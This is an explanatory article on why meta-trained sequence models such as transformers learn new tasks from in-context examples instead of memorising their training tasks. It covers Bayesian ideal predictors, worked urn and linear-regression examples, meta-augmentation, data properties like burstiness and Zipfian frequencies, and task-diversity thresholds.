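# Why meta-trained sequence models learn in context instead of memorising their training tasks

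## What it means to learn in context rather than memorise

In-context learning is the ability of a trained sequence model to improve its predictions by using examples in its input, with no change to the model itself. A sequence model is a neural network that reads a series of items and predicts what comes next; large language models are the best-known kind. Given a few worked examples of an unfamiliar labelling rule, such a model often labels the next case correctly. The alternative is in-weights learning, in which training stores the answers in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards.

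A single correct answer doesn't show whether a model learned the task in context or memorised it during training. The difference shows on problems that were not in the training data. Researchers therefore study the question mostly in small models that they train from scratch on artificial problems, where they control exactly which problems the training data contains.

### Meta-training

In this literature, a task is one learning problem, such as a fixed rule that links inputs to labels. Ordinary training fits a network to one task, while meta-training fits it to many, with each training sequence presenting examples of one task. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes meta-training as a loop of four steps: clear whatever the model retains from the previous sequence, pick a task at random, generate a sequence of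 examples from that task, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the prediction error on that sequence.

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, applied this to image classification. A sequence consists of images x₁, x₂, … with their labels y₁, y₂, …, all from one task. What a label means can change from task to task, so that label 3 may stand for sevens in one sequence and for ones in another. At every point the model receives the labelled examples so far and a new image, the query, whose label it has to predict. Training minimises

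J = average over tasks of [ ℓ(ŷ₁, y₁) + ℓ(ŷ₂, y₂) + … + ℓ(ŷ_N, y_N) ]

where ŷⱼ is the prediction for image xⱼ given only the pairs that precede it. The loss ℓ is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs 0.11 (with natural logarithms) and a probability of 0.1 costs 2.30.

The sum runs over every prefix of the sequence, including the empty one. Its first term covers a query with no examples before it, where only stored knowledge can help, and its last covers a query with N − 1 examples before it. A model can lower the total either by doing well from the start or by improving quickly as examples come in, and the formula does not distinguish between the two.

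After meta-training, the researchers freeze the weights and test the model on new sequences, some from tasks in the training set ("seen" tasks) and some from new tasks. Kirsch and colleagues use images held back from training even for seen tasks, so a good score on those tasks means that the model has stored the rule and can apply it to new images.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of these experiments use a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. It turns each item of the sequence into a list of numbers, which a stack of layers revises one after another. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. For the position where the model is making a prediction, it computes a score for each position it can read from, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and takes an average of those positions' contents weighted by these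 shares. Several of these look-ups, called attention heads, run in parallel. The second part, the feed-forward layer, is a small network that transforms the list at each position separately. Both parts add their output to the existing list, so later layers can still use what earlier ones computed.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, points out that attention lets a query draw on the examples before it. Some combinations of attention heads perform specific operations. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it. The feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability work, attributes much of the retrieval of stored facts to these layers.

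In-context learning takes place entirely in the temporary numbers that a model computes from each sequence, while its weights stay the same for every sequence. It is only roughly right to say that attention learns in context and the feed-forward layers memorise. Attention also has weights, which are set by training and determine what it picks out from the sequence, and a learned procedure can use both parts. In-context learning doesn't require a transformer either. Genewein and colleagues also meta-train LSTMs, an older type of network that carries a memory of fixed size from one item to the next.

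### Four behaviours and a test

Kirsch and colleagues sort the behaviour of meta-trained models into four types, according to whether the model learns and whether it generalises. A model learns if its predictions improve as it sees more examples in the sequence, and it generalises if it performs well on tasks outside its training set.

In task memorisation, the model does well on seen tasks from the first query and fails on new ones. In task identification, it starts poorly and improves only because the examples reveal which training task it has been given; it then applies the stored answer. In zero-shot generalisation, the model does well on new tasks without any examples. For instance, a model that has learned to recognise digits in many typefaces might read a new typeface straight away. A general-purpose learner starts poorly and improves with more examples, both on seen tasks and on significantly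 different new ones.

Kirsch and colleagues tell these apart by subtracting the accuracy of the first prediction in a sequence from the accuracy of the last. They do this for a seen task, an unseen task built from the same images, and unseen tasks built from other image collections, such as pictures of clothing.

| Behaviour | Seen tasks: first prediction | Seen tasks: last minus first | Unseen tasks: first prediction | Unseen tasks: last minus first |
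|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task memorisation | good | about zero | poor | about zero |
| Task identification | poor | large | poor | about zero |
| Zero-shot generalisation | good | about zero | good | about zero |
| General-purpose learning | poor | large | poor | large |

The subtraction alone is not quite enough, because a difference of zero on every task fits memorisation, zero-shot generalisation and a model that has learned nothing and guesses throughout. One also has to check how good the first prediction is. The opposite mistake, probably more common, is to treat any steep improvement within a sequence as evidence that the model can learn a new task. Such improvement is in-context learning by the usual definition, since the model uses the examples and its weights do not change. But if it occurs only on seen tasks, the examples have only helped the model pick out a task it already knows.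 Only the last column shows whether the model can learn a new rule.

### Two ideal predictors

The test classifies models by their scores. A more precise method is to compare a model's predictions with those of an ideal predictor. For simple tasks, probability theory gives two such predictors.

Both work by the same recipe. Start with a list of candidate tasks and give each a weight that expresses how probable it is before any example has come in. These weights are the prior. When examples arrive, multiply each weight by the probability that the task in question would have produced those examples, and rescale so that the weights again add up to one. The result is the posterior. To predict the next item, let every candidate task make its own prediction and take the average, weighted by the posterior:

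P(next item | examples) = Σ P(task | examples) × P(next item | task, examples)

The two predictors differ in which candidate tasks they consider. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) define the memorising predictor as having a prior over only the tasks in the training set. The generalising predictor has a prior over the whole distribution from which those tasks were drawn, and if that distribution is continuous, the sum over tasks becomes an integral. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) had already included both kinds of prior in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. Their running example is predicting dice rolls, where the prior can cover a finite collection of dice or every possible die. In linear regression, the memorising predictor is a weighted average of stored solutions, while the generalising predictor is ridge regression,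 a standard fitting method.

A memorising predictor can thus show either task memorisation or task identification, depending on how much the query reveals about the task. If the query alone identifies the task, the posterior concentrates on one candidate before the first label arrives, and accuracy is high from the start. Otherwise, the predictor has to identify the task from the examples, and accuracy rises as it sees more of them.

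Wurgaft and colleagues use urns of coloured balls as one of their test cases, and a small version shows how much the two predictors can differ. Suppose training used three urns, with 20%, 50% and 80% red balls. A new urn yields 40 red balls in 100 draws, with each ball put back before the next draw. The task is to estimate the probability that the next ball is red.

The memorising predictor starts with a weight of one third on each stored urn. The 50% urn produces a given sequence of 100 draws with 40 reds with probability 0.5¹⁰⁰, and the 20% urn produces it with probability 0.2⁴⁰ × 0.8⁶⁰. The sequence is about 4,700 times more probable under the 50% urn than under the 20% urn, and its probability under the 80% urn is negligible by comparison. Nearly all the weight therefore goes to the 50% urn, and the prediction is 0.50.

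The generalising predictor treats every share of red from 0 to 100% as equally likely before any draws. With this uniform prior, the prediction simplifies to Laplace's eighteenth-century rule, which is the number of reds plus one, divided by the number of draws plus two. For 40 reds in 100 draws, that gives 41/102, or about 0.40.

More draws do not make the memorising predictor more accurate. If reds keep coming up 40% of the time, the 50% urn remains the best match among the three, and its weight gets closer to one. The predictor would have been more accurate with fewer draws. After 4 reds in 10 draws, the posterior is still spread over the urns, at roughly 69%, 29% and 2% for the 50%, 20% and 80% urns, and the weighted average is 0.417. Laplace's rule gives 5/12, which is also 0.417. So the two predictors can agree almost exactly on a short sequence, and an experimenter who stopped there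 could not tell which of them a model resembled.

### Why training should favour memorising

The ranking reverses on the urns from training. The table gives the total loss over 100 draws, which depends on the number of reds but not their order.

| 100 draws | Memorising predictor | Generalising predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 20 red, from the 20% training urn | 51.1 | 52.3 |
| 50 red, from the 50% training urn | 70.4 | 71.4 |
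| 40 red, from the new urn | 70.4 | 69.4 |

The memorising predictor only has to identify which of three urns is in use. Ortega and colleagues give a bound showing that this uncertainty adds at most log 3, about 1.1, to its total loss over a sequence of any length. The generalising predictor has to estimate the share of red from scratch, and its extra loss keeps growing slowly with the length of the sequence. The per-item gap between the two can also take very long to close. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) compares the corresponding predictors on training tasks for sequences in which the order of the symbols carries information. The best memorising predictor is close to its final performance after about 100 symbols, while the best generalising one needs about 10,000 to become comparable.

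An unlucky draw can favour either predictor on a single sequence, but the average cannot go the other way. Ortega and colleagues showed that the predictor with the lowest expected loss in meta-training is the Bayesian average over the training tasks. Any other predictor does worse by an amount equal to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is zero only when they are identical. When the training set is a finite list of tasks, that unique optimum is the memorising predictor. (Genewein and colleagues avoid the conflict in their own experiments by drawing coins with every possible bias, so that Laplace's rule is itself the optimum.)

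A theorem about the optimum does not guarantee that a network reaches it. According to *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), some setting of the weights must represent the optimal predictor, and training must find that setting. Both conditions can hold in practice. In the experiments of *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), trained recurrent networks were virtually indistinguishable from the Bayesian optimum for their training tasks.

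As expected, many networks trained on a fixed list of tasks become the memorising predictor and fail on all other tasks. But Kirsch and colleagues found that transformers trained on enough tasks learned tasks they had never seen, and Wurgaft and colleagues found transformers whose outputs matched the generalising predictor, even though the memorising one would have fitted the training data better. We therefore need to explain why training sometimes produces the predictor with the higher loss.

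## Training data that cannot be answered from memory

The memorising predictor has the lowest expected loss on any finite list of training tasks, but the data set affects how large its advantage is and how long a network takes to approach its performance. A network can bring its training loss close to zero without using the examples in its input if a stored rule can answer every query immediately. Using the examples reduces the loss faster when stored answers contradict each other or take a long time to learn.

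### When one function solves every task

*Meta-Learning without Memorization* (Yin, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the first case with images of rotated objects. Each object is a task, and the model has to predict how far the object has turned from its reference position. That position is arbitrary, so the model needs a few labelled images of an unfamiliar object to determine the angle. For the 50 training objects, however, a network can store the reference positions, recognise the object in the query and calculate the angle. A network that does this doesn't need the labelled images during training, and it fails on new objects.

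This differs from ordinary overfitting because the network still does well on new images of the training objects. Yin and colleagues call it complete memorisation and define it by I(ŷ; D | x, θ) = 0, which means that the examples D carry no information about the prediction ŷ once the query x and the weights θ are given. It is task memorisation, one of the four behaviours described earlier.

Tasks are mutually exclusive if no single function from query to answer solves them all. Rajendran, Irpan and Jang (2020), in *Meta-Learning Requires Meta-Augmentation*, describe two such tasks. In one, the model must answer 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat, and in the other the labels are swapped. If both tasks are equally common, a model that ignores the examples in its context is wrong half the time, whatever it has memorised.

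Researchers who built image benchmarks for meta-learning had usually reassigned the labels at random for every task, which made the tasks mutually exclusive. Yin and colleagues removed this protection from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. They gave each character one fixed label from 1 to 20 and tested on new characters, with 20 characters per task and one example of each. MAML, a widely used method that learns a set of starting weights and then adapts them to each task by a few steps of gradient descent, got 7.8% right, where chance is 5%. (MAML is not in-context learning in the strict sense, since its weights change for each task, but it can fail in the same way. Its starting weights already solved the training tasks, so it hardly learned to adapt.)

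Their remedy was to charge the model for the information in its weights. Each weight becomes a normal distribution with a learned mean μ and standard deviation σ, from which training draws a value at every step. The loss becomes

prediction loss + β × KL( N(μ, σ²) ‖ N(0, 1) )

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the weights, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 holds no information and costs nothing. Pinning the same weight down to a standard deviation of 0.01 costs about 4.1. The penalty covers only the weights that play no part in adapting to the examples, so it limits what the model can store but not how it processes its input.

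With this penalty, MAML's accuracy on the Omniglot test rose from 7.8% to 83.3%. The penalty also helped a conditional neural process, which condenses the examples into a summary without changing its weights. The process's mean squared error on new objects in the rotation problem fell from 8.48 to 2.89, whereas weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, only reduced it to 6.86. The network still memorises if the penalty's strength, β, is too small, but too large a β prevents it from storing what it needs for any task. In the rotation problem, models that memorised had lower training error than models that used the examples, as expected from the theorem about the memorising predictor.

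In *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness*, Pan, Rajak and Shrivastava (2021) instead rewarded the model for keeping its internal representations of different tasks far apart. The model computes these representations from the examples, so it has to use the examples to separate them. Accuracy on Omniglot with fixed labels rose by about 36%. In principle, a model could earn this reward just by telling its training tasks apart, without being able to learn a new one.

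### Changing the labels

Rajendran and colleagues changed the training data but not the loss. Ordinary data augmentation, which is standard in image recognition, alters the inputs and keeps the labels, for example by rotating a photograph of a dog. This adds training images, but if dogs have label 0 in every task, the model can still label the rotated photographs correctly from memory.

The difference can be put in terms of conditional entropy, H(Y|X), the uncertainty that remains about the label Y once the input X is known. Rotation leaves it unchanged. Meta-augmentation, as Rajendran and colleagues call their method, increases it. They draw a random key ε for each task and use it to transform the labels of the examples and of the query alike. If the input, the original label and the key can always be recovered from the input and the new label, then

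H(Y′|X) = H(Y|X) + H(ε)

where Y′ is the new label. For dogs and cats, the key can be "keep the labels" or "swap them", with equal probability. The uncertainty rises from zero to one bit, and a single labelled example in the input supplies that bit. If the key is a random permutation of ten labels, a model that ignores the examples can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.1, at a loss of 2.30 per query.

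The recipe also works for regression, where there are no labels to shuffle. Rajendran and colleagues added the same random offset to all the angles in a task, and MAML's error on the rotation problem fell from 3.74 to 2.34. In 2019, Yin and colleagues had reported an error of 5.39 for plain MAML and 2.26 with their penalty. Rajendran and colleagues got a lower baseline error by switching off weight decay, so part of the improvement reported in 2019 was due to a poor weight decay setting in the baseline.

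Training usually shuffles labels and mixes classes in new ways at the same time, so either could explain the benefit. Rajendran and colleagues separated the two on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Each task had five classes with one example of each, so chance was 20%. MAML reached 30.2% on new classes when trained with fixed groups of classes and fixed labels. Shuffling the labels within the same groups raised this to 42.7%, and mixing the classes across groups as well raised it to 46.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from the contradictory labels. Prototypical networks scored 32.5% with or without shuffling inside the groups, because they classify a query by comparing it with the examples and cannot attach a fixed label to an image.

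Models do not always memorise their training tasks when the data allow it. On an easier version of Omniglot, with five characters per task, MAML reached 98.1% accuracy on new characters even with fixed groups and labels, when training stopped early enough. Rajendran and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data.

A more serious limitation is that mutual exclusivity prevents task memorisation but not task identification. With only the two dog-and-cat tasks, a model can store both rules and use the examples just to choose between them. To make that difficult as well, the training set needs many more tasks.

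### Generating tasks by projection and permutation

Kirsch and colleagues generated such a supply from a single labelled dataset, like the MNIST set of handwritten digits.

1. Write each image as a list x̄ of N numbers, one for each pixel value.
2. For each of K tasks, draw an N × N matrix A, with every entry taken from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/N. Also draw a random permutation ρ of the labels.
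3. Within that task, replace every image x̄ by Ax̄ and every label ȳ by ρ(ȳ).
4. Meta-train on these K tasks as described earlier.

Multiplying by A is a random linear projection, which makes each new number a weighted sum of all the old pixels. The result looks like noise to a person, but the same matrix applies to every image in the task. Images that were close together mostly stay close, so a learner can still compare a query with the examples. The projection loses the arrangement of the pixels. Kirsch and colleagues consider this acceptable because simple fully connected networks learn equally well from images that have been randomly rotated in this way.

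A picture with only two pixels shows what happens. Suppose that a handwritten seven is x̄ = (2, 1), and that two tasks treat it like this:

| | Rows of the matrix A | Input the model receives | Label for sevens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | (0.5, −1) and (1, 0.5) | (0, 2.5) | 3 |
| Task 2 | (−1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) | (−1.5, 2) | 1 |

One picture now has two labels, but a single function can give both, so the tasks are not mutually exclusive. The model receives only transformed versions of the picture, (0, 2.5) with label 3 and (−1.5, 2) with label 1. The labels would contradict each other only if the two tasks used the same matrix but different permutations.

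Real images make this loophole easy to exploit. Pictures of digits make up a tiny part of all possible images (their corners, for instance, are almost always black), and each matrix moves that part to a different place. A single projected image can therefore be enough to reveal which matrix produced it, and with it the permutation. Kirsch and colleagues have evidence that networks can exploit this. They trained an ordinary classifier on one projected image at a time, with no examples in the input. It fitted many tasks at once, and the number it could fit grew roughly in proportion to the size of the network, but it failed on tasks with new matrices. Since the image was its only input, it must have recognised the training tasks from the image.

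If every sequence came with a fresh matrix, the entries of Ax̄ for any picture would be independent normal draws with variance |x̄|²/N, where |x̄| is the length of x̄. The model could then learn nothing about the original from a single projected image except this length. A fresh permutation would make even the length useless for guessing the first label, so the model could succeed only by using the examples. With a finite K, memorisation remains possible in principle but requires more storage as K grows, and the number of generated tasks determines whether the model memorises or learns in context.

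### In-context learning with fixed labels

Language models learn in context even though nobody shuffles the meanings of words between their training documents. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for features of natural data that might have the same effect as deliberate meta-training. They again used Omniglot, which has 1,623 characters, each drawn by 20 people. In their basic set-up, each character (or "class") kept one label throughout training. A model could in principle answer every query from memory, so the tasks were not mutually exclusive.

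Each training sequence contained eight labelled images and a query, and the loss counted only the prediction for the query. In bursty sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight images. A second class also appeared three times, so the model could not solve the task by giving the most frequent label. In the other sequences, all images were drawn at random from the whole collection of about 1,600 classes. The query's class appeared among the eight images in only about one in 200 of these sequences, so memory was practically the only way to answer.

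After training, Chan and colleagues gave the transformer two tests. For in-context learning, they showed it four examples each of two unseen characters, one randomly labelled 0 and the other 1, and then a query showing one of them. They compared only the scores for these two labels, so chance was 50%. For in-weights learning, they used training characters with their usual labels and kept the query's character out of the context. Chance on this test was about 1 in 1,600.

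A higher proportion of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning. This is probably because finding a matching image and copying its label works for every class. Every bursty sequence can train that procedure, whereas the model gets better at recalling a particular character's label only when that character appears.

The number of classes had a similar effect. With the share of bursty sequences fixed at 90%, increasing the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 strengthened in-context learning and weakened in-weights learning. Each class then appears one-sixteenth as often, which delays memorisation, but the model with 1,600 classes had memorised less even after the same number of exposures per class. Neither many classes nor burstiness was enough on its own. Chan and colleagues also rotated and mirrored the characters to get 12,800 classes, which shifted the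 balance further towards in-context learning. That result is harder to interpret because some characters are symmetrical and look the same under two different labels.

Next they varied the meaning of a class by giving each character several possible labels. Each sequence used one of these labels, chosen at random and kept the same throughout. This is a partial form of mutual exclusivity. With two equally likely labels, a model that relies on memory has a loss of at least 0.69 per query, while copying the label from the context still gives the right answer. In-context learning increased with the number of labels.

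Chan and colleagues were surprised to find that in-context learning tended to increase with variation within a class, while in-weights learning declined. They compared classes made up of one repeated image, the same image with added noise, and the full set of 20 people's drawings. Variation makes copying from the context harder, because the query no longer looks exactly like any example, but it interferes with memory more. To answer from memory, the network must connect every way of drawing a character with its label, whereas in context it only has to match the query to one of a few images. The hardest condition limited both kinds of learning.

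These properties make memorisation slower or less accurate, but not impossible. That was enough for a transformer to learn in context, even on data it could have memorised. In some runs, however, the tendency to learn in context weakened as training went on.

Chan and colleagues also replaced the transformer with recurrent networks, including LSTMs, of the same depth and width and with a similar number of weights. Across 60 training runs with different settings, no recurrent network performed above chance on the in-context test. They were also no better than the transformer at in-weights learning, so a stronger tendency to memorise doesn't explain the failure. These 2022 experiments covered only one kind of data and fairly small networks. Recurrent networks can learn in context on simpler problems, and those in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* did so near-optimally.

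### Common and rare classes together

In the experiments so far, all classes were equally frequent, and models gained one ability only by losing the other. Language models have both abilities, and the words they train on differ enormously in frequency. Chan and colleagues therefore trained models on 12,800 classes with a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank r appears with probability proportional to 1/r^α. A larger α makes the distribution more skewed, and α = 0 makes all classes equally frequent.

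At α = 0 the model learned in context and memorised nothing. As the skew increased, it memorised the ten most common classes and gradually lost in-context learning. At α = 1, which is close to the value for many natural languages, it did well on both tests.

The class frequencies make this plausible. With 12,800 classes and α = 1, the ten most common classes account for about 29% of all appearances, enough for the model to memorise them quickly. The rarer half of the classes together account for about 7%, and each appears too seldom for the model to memorise its label, so copying from the context remains useful. Accuracy from memory outside the top ten stayed at chance for every exponent. At α = 3, the three most common classes make up 97% of the data, so the model can answer almost everything from memory.

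The balance at α = 1 is less even than the main test suggests, because that test compares only the two labels in the context. When Chan and colleagues let the model choose among all labels, its in-context accuracy was lower, though still well above chance, because it chose a label from the context less often. They also note that the best exponent may depend on the training set-up, so the match with natural language could be partly a coincidence.

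### Why these properties matter

*Toward Understanding In-context vs. In-weight Learning*, by Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), proposed a common explanation. (Stephanie Chan led the Omniglot study.) Their theoretical model has two predictors and a gate. One predictor uses only the query and stores a separate answer for each possible input. The other averages the examples' labels, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. The gate learns which predictor has the lower error for each input.

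The stored answer improves with the number n of times that the input has appeared in training. With C possible labels, the main term in its excess loss is

(C − 1)/2 × log n / n

For ten labels, this is about 1.04 after an input has appeared 10 times and 0.03 after 1,000. The other predictor's loss depends on how many of the context examples are irrelevant, not on n. It lies between about 0.13 and 0.70 with eight examples, half of them irrelevant, and the settings that Bryan Chan and colleagues use to illustrate their bounds. The gate should therefore use the context for an input that has appeared 10 times and memory for one that has appeared 1,000 times.

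Most of the Omniglot findings fit this account. Having many classes keeps n small for each class, and varied drawings or labels make the stored answer less accurate for a given n. Burstiness reduces the share of irrelevant examples. A Zipfian distribution produces some inputs with a large n and many with a small one, so the gate in a single model can favour memory for some inputs and context for others. Bryan Chan and colleagues conclude that the shape of the distribution matters because it affects how well a model can learn to answer from memory.

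The account was tested by training small transformers on five common and five rare classes of artificial data, with one labelled example in the context. To show which source a model used, the labels were changed at test time so that the context was right and memorised answers were wrong. As the training set grew from 64 sequences to about a million, models switched from the context to memory, first for the common classes and later for the rare ones. In between, a single model used memory for the common classes and the context for the rare ones. With twice as much noise in the inputs, models did not switch within this range. When the context held four examples but too few were relevant, models did not learn to use it.

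The gate is a simplification, since a transformer has no such separate component and learns both abilities at the same time through shared weights. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) analysed this simultaneous learning directly in a two-layer transformer that has attention but no feed-forward layers. The network reads pairs of symbols and must predict the second symbol of a pair. It can store the usual partner of each common symbol, or form an induction head and copy the partner from earlier in the sequence.

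In their experiments the stored associations came first, and from then on they reduced the training signal for the induction head. Let f be the share of queries with rare symbols, which the network cannot memorise, and v the share of common queries whose partner differs from the usual one. Musat and colleagues proved that, once the stored associations are strong and the vocabulary is large, the signal shrinks to a fraction

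f + (1 − f) × v

of what it would be without them. If 10% of queries are rare and 20% of the others have an unusual partner, the fraction is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28. This is exactly the share of queries that memory gets wrong. If memory could answer everything, the signal would vanish. A second theorem states that if the relevant pair appears b times in a long context, the signal is about b times as strong as with one appearance.

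The gating theory compares the accuracy of finished predictors, and this result complements it by describing how fast the ability to copy develops. The result relies on strong assumptions, including that part of each attention head stays fixed during training, but it points to the same helpful properties as the gating theory. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) likewise describes the trade-off as depending on burstiness, Zipfian frequencies and variation within classes.

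### Tests on natural data

The evidence so far comes from handwritten characters and artificial symbols. Bryan Chan and colleagues also tried a small experiment on Gemini Nano 1, a language model with 1.8 billion weights. They trained it further on eight questions about where certain people live, with made-up answers. Before this training, when the prompt included an invented city as a person's home, the model always named that city. Afterwards it sometimes gave the memorised answer instead. Eight questions are very few, but the result fits the theory that a model uses the context less when it has stored the answers better.

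In *Eliciting In-Context Learning in Vision-Language Models for Videos*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran a larger test on Ego4D, a collection of videos that people filmed with wearable cameras. The model receives up to 16 clips with descriptions and has to describe a further clip, the query. They built training data with burstiness, skewed frequencies and varied wording, then removed these properties one at a time. For burstiness, half of the clips in the context shared the query's verb (such as "cut") and the other half shared its noun (such as "carrot"), but none shared both, so the model could not copy a description.

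When the training data had all the properties, the model's descriptions of actions absent from training kept improving as it received more examples. Two existing video models, Kosmos-2 and Otter, did not improve with more examples, though they were trained on far more data. When Yu and colleagues chose the training contexts at random, the benefit of adding examples levelled off or reversed after four. Training on only the 100 most common actions also noticeably weakened in-context learning. Training on the top 500 weakened it slightly but gave better descriptions when the model received no examples, another instance of the trade-off. Replacing varied wording with standard terms made the least difference.

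These results extend the Omniglot findings to realistic material, with two reservations. First, the system contained a pretrained, frozen language model, so the experiment shows what helps such a model use video examples but is weaker evidence of how in-context learning arises. Second, the test of skewed frequencies limited the training set to the 100 most common actions, which removed the long tail of rare actions but also greatly reduced the number of distinct ones. Either change could explain the weaker result.

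## How many training tasks are needed

Kirsch and colleagues found that a transformer that reads labelled examples before the query could fit more training tasks than their single-image classifier. Beyond a certain model size and number of training tasks, the transformer could also solve new tasks, which it could not have done by memorisation alone.

As the number of training tasks grew, the transformer moved from task memorisation to task identification and then to general-purpose learning, which worked even on tasks built from a different image collection. General-purpose learning required at least 2¹³ (8,192) training tasks. A transformer that had reached this phase seemed to have no upper limit on the number of tasks it could handle, because a procedure that learns from examples doesn't need to store each task separately.

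For a single network, the last transition is abrupt. Kirsch and colleagues trained a small transformer on handwritten digits with 32 random seeds at each of several task counts, and almost every run ended up clearly memorising or clearly generalising. Among the memorising runs, the final training loss rose with the number of tasks, because a network of fixed size had more to store. From about 6,000 tasks, some runs reached a lower training loss by generalising, and at higher counts all of them did. Perfect memorisation has the lowest possible loss, but these networks memorised imperfectly, which gave a higher loss than learning from the examples.

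The figure of 8,192 depends on the experiment. In another of the paper's experiments, models still memorised with 16,384 tasks and generalised with 65,536. The transition was also smoother when the training data were pictures of clothing.

### A problem with two known solutions

Nobody can write down the ideal predictors for image classification, so these experiments cannot show how close a transformer comes to either of them. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, chose a problem for which both have a formula. In their linear regression problem, a task is a list w of eight numbers. Each example has an input x, also a list of eight numbers, and a label

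y = w·x + noise

where w·x means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The entries of w and x come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise has variance σ² = 0.25. A sequence contains 16 examples of one task, and the transformer predicts each label from its input and the pairs that precede it.

Raventós and colleagues fixed a pool of training tasks, then for each sequence picked a task from it and generated new inputs and noise. Only the tasks repeated during training, so a model could not succeed by memorising individual examples.

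For this problem, the memorising predictor's weighted average of the stored tasks w₁, w₂, … is

ŵ = Σᵢ pᵢ wᵢ, with pᵢ proportional to exp( −Σⱼ (yⱼ − wᵢ·xⱼ)² / 2σ² )

The sum in the exponent adds up the squared errors that task wᵢ would make on the examples so far, so tasks that fit badly get almost no weight. Raventós and colleagues call this the discrete minimum mean squared error estimator, or dMMSE. The generalising predictor is ridge regression:

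ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here the rows of X are the example inputs, y is the list of their labels, and I is the identity matrix. Without the term σ²I, this would be the ordinary least-squares fit. The term pulls the estimate towards zero, which helps when the examples are few and noisy, and it matters less as examples accumulate. The pool doesn't appear in the formula.

A case with two dimensions instead of eight shows how the predictors treat an unseen task. Suppose the pool contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and the new task is w = (1, 0.8). The first example has input (1, 0) and label 1, and the second has input (0, 1) and label 0.8, with no noise in either label. The query is (1, 2), so the correct answer is 1 + 1.6 = 2.6.

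The stored task (1, 0) has a squared error of 0.64 on the two examples, and (0, 1) has 1.04. With σ² = 0.25, their weights are proportional to exp(−1.28) = 0.278 and exp(−2.08) = 0.125. The third task fits so badly that its weight is negligible. Rescaled to sum to 1, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31. The first task predicts 1 and the second predicts 2, so the combined prediction is 0.69 × 1 + 0.31 × 2 = 1.31. For ridge regression, XᵀX is the identity matrix, so the estimate is (1, 0.8) divided by 1.25, which is (0.8, 0.64), and the prediction is 2.08.

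The table also covers 20 examples (ten copies of each) and a pool with a fourth task, (0.9, 0.9), which is close to the new task.

| Prediction (correct answer: 2.6) | 2 examples | 20 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising predictor, three stored tasks | 1.31 | 1.00 |
| Memorising predictor, four stored tasks | 2.29 | 2.70 |
| Ridge regression | 2.08 | 2.54 |

With three stored tasks, extra examples make the memorising predictor settle on (1, 0) and do worse, as in the urn example. Adding the fourth task brings it close to the right answer. A memorising predictor can therefore do well on new tasks if its pool is dense enough that every new task is close to a stored one. So good performance on new tasks after training on a large pool doesn't by itself show that a transformer has stopped memorising. One has to compare the transformer with the memorising predictor for the same pool.

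### The threshold

Raventós and colleagues made this comparison with an eight-layer transformer and pools of up to 2²⁰ (about a million) tasks. With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformer performed like the memorising predictor, near-optimally on the training tasks and badly on new ones. As the pools grew further, both approached ridge regression, but the transformer did so much faster. It clearly outperformed the memorising predictor on new tasks but did slightly worse on the training tasks, so it was not fully minimising its training loss.

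A larger pool leaves fewer sequences for each task, so the transformer may not have trained long enough to memorise the tasks. The standard run had 500,000 steps of 256 sequences each, or 128 million sequences in total. That is 2 million per task with 64 tasks, but only about 3,900 with 2¹⁵ = 32,768 tasks. If this were the whole explanation, more training data would bring the model closer to the memorising predictor at every pool size.

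Raventós and colleagues therefore kept the pools fixed and increased the number of sequences per step to 512 and then to 1,024. With pools of up to 2¹⁴ (16,384) tasks, the extra data moved the model towards memorising or away from ridge regression, as expected. With 2¹⁵ tasks or more, it moved the model's predictions closer to ridge regression, on both new and training tasks. The task-diversity threshold for this model therefore lies between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks. Doubling the number of steps instead of the sequences per step gave the same result.

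This definition of the threshold requires more than good performance on new tasks. With 2¹⁰ tasks, the transformer already did better on new tasks than the memorising predictor, but more training would have eroded that advantage. The threshold is the pool size at which the effect of more training reverses. Raventós and colleagues infer that the transition would become perfectly sharp with unlimited sequences per task, extrapolating from a fourfold range of data.

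They extended the range with a smaller, four-layer model, whose threshold lies between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. The threshold did not move when they trained on eight times as much data. For smaller pools, they recorded the step at which the model came closest to ridge regression before drifting away. Up to 2¹⁰ tasks, that step grew roughly as the number of tasks to the power 0.47, so doubling the pool delayed it by a factor of about 1.4. With larger pools, the model was still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps, well past the point where this rule predicts it would start to drift away. This suggests that larger pools change the course of training rather than just slowing it. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the learning rate fell to zero over each run, which would also keep a model from drifting away late in training.

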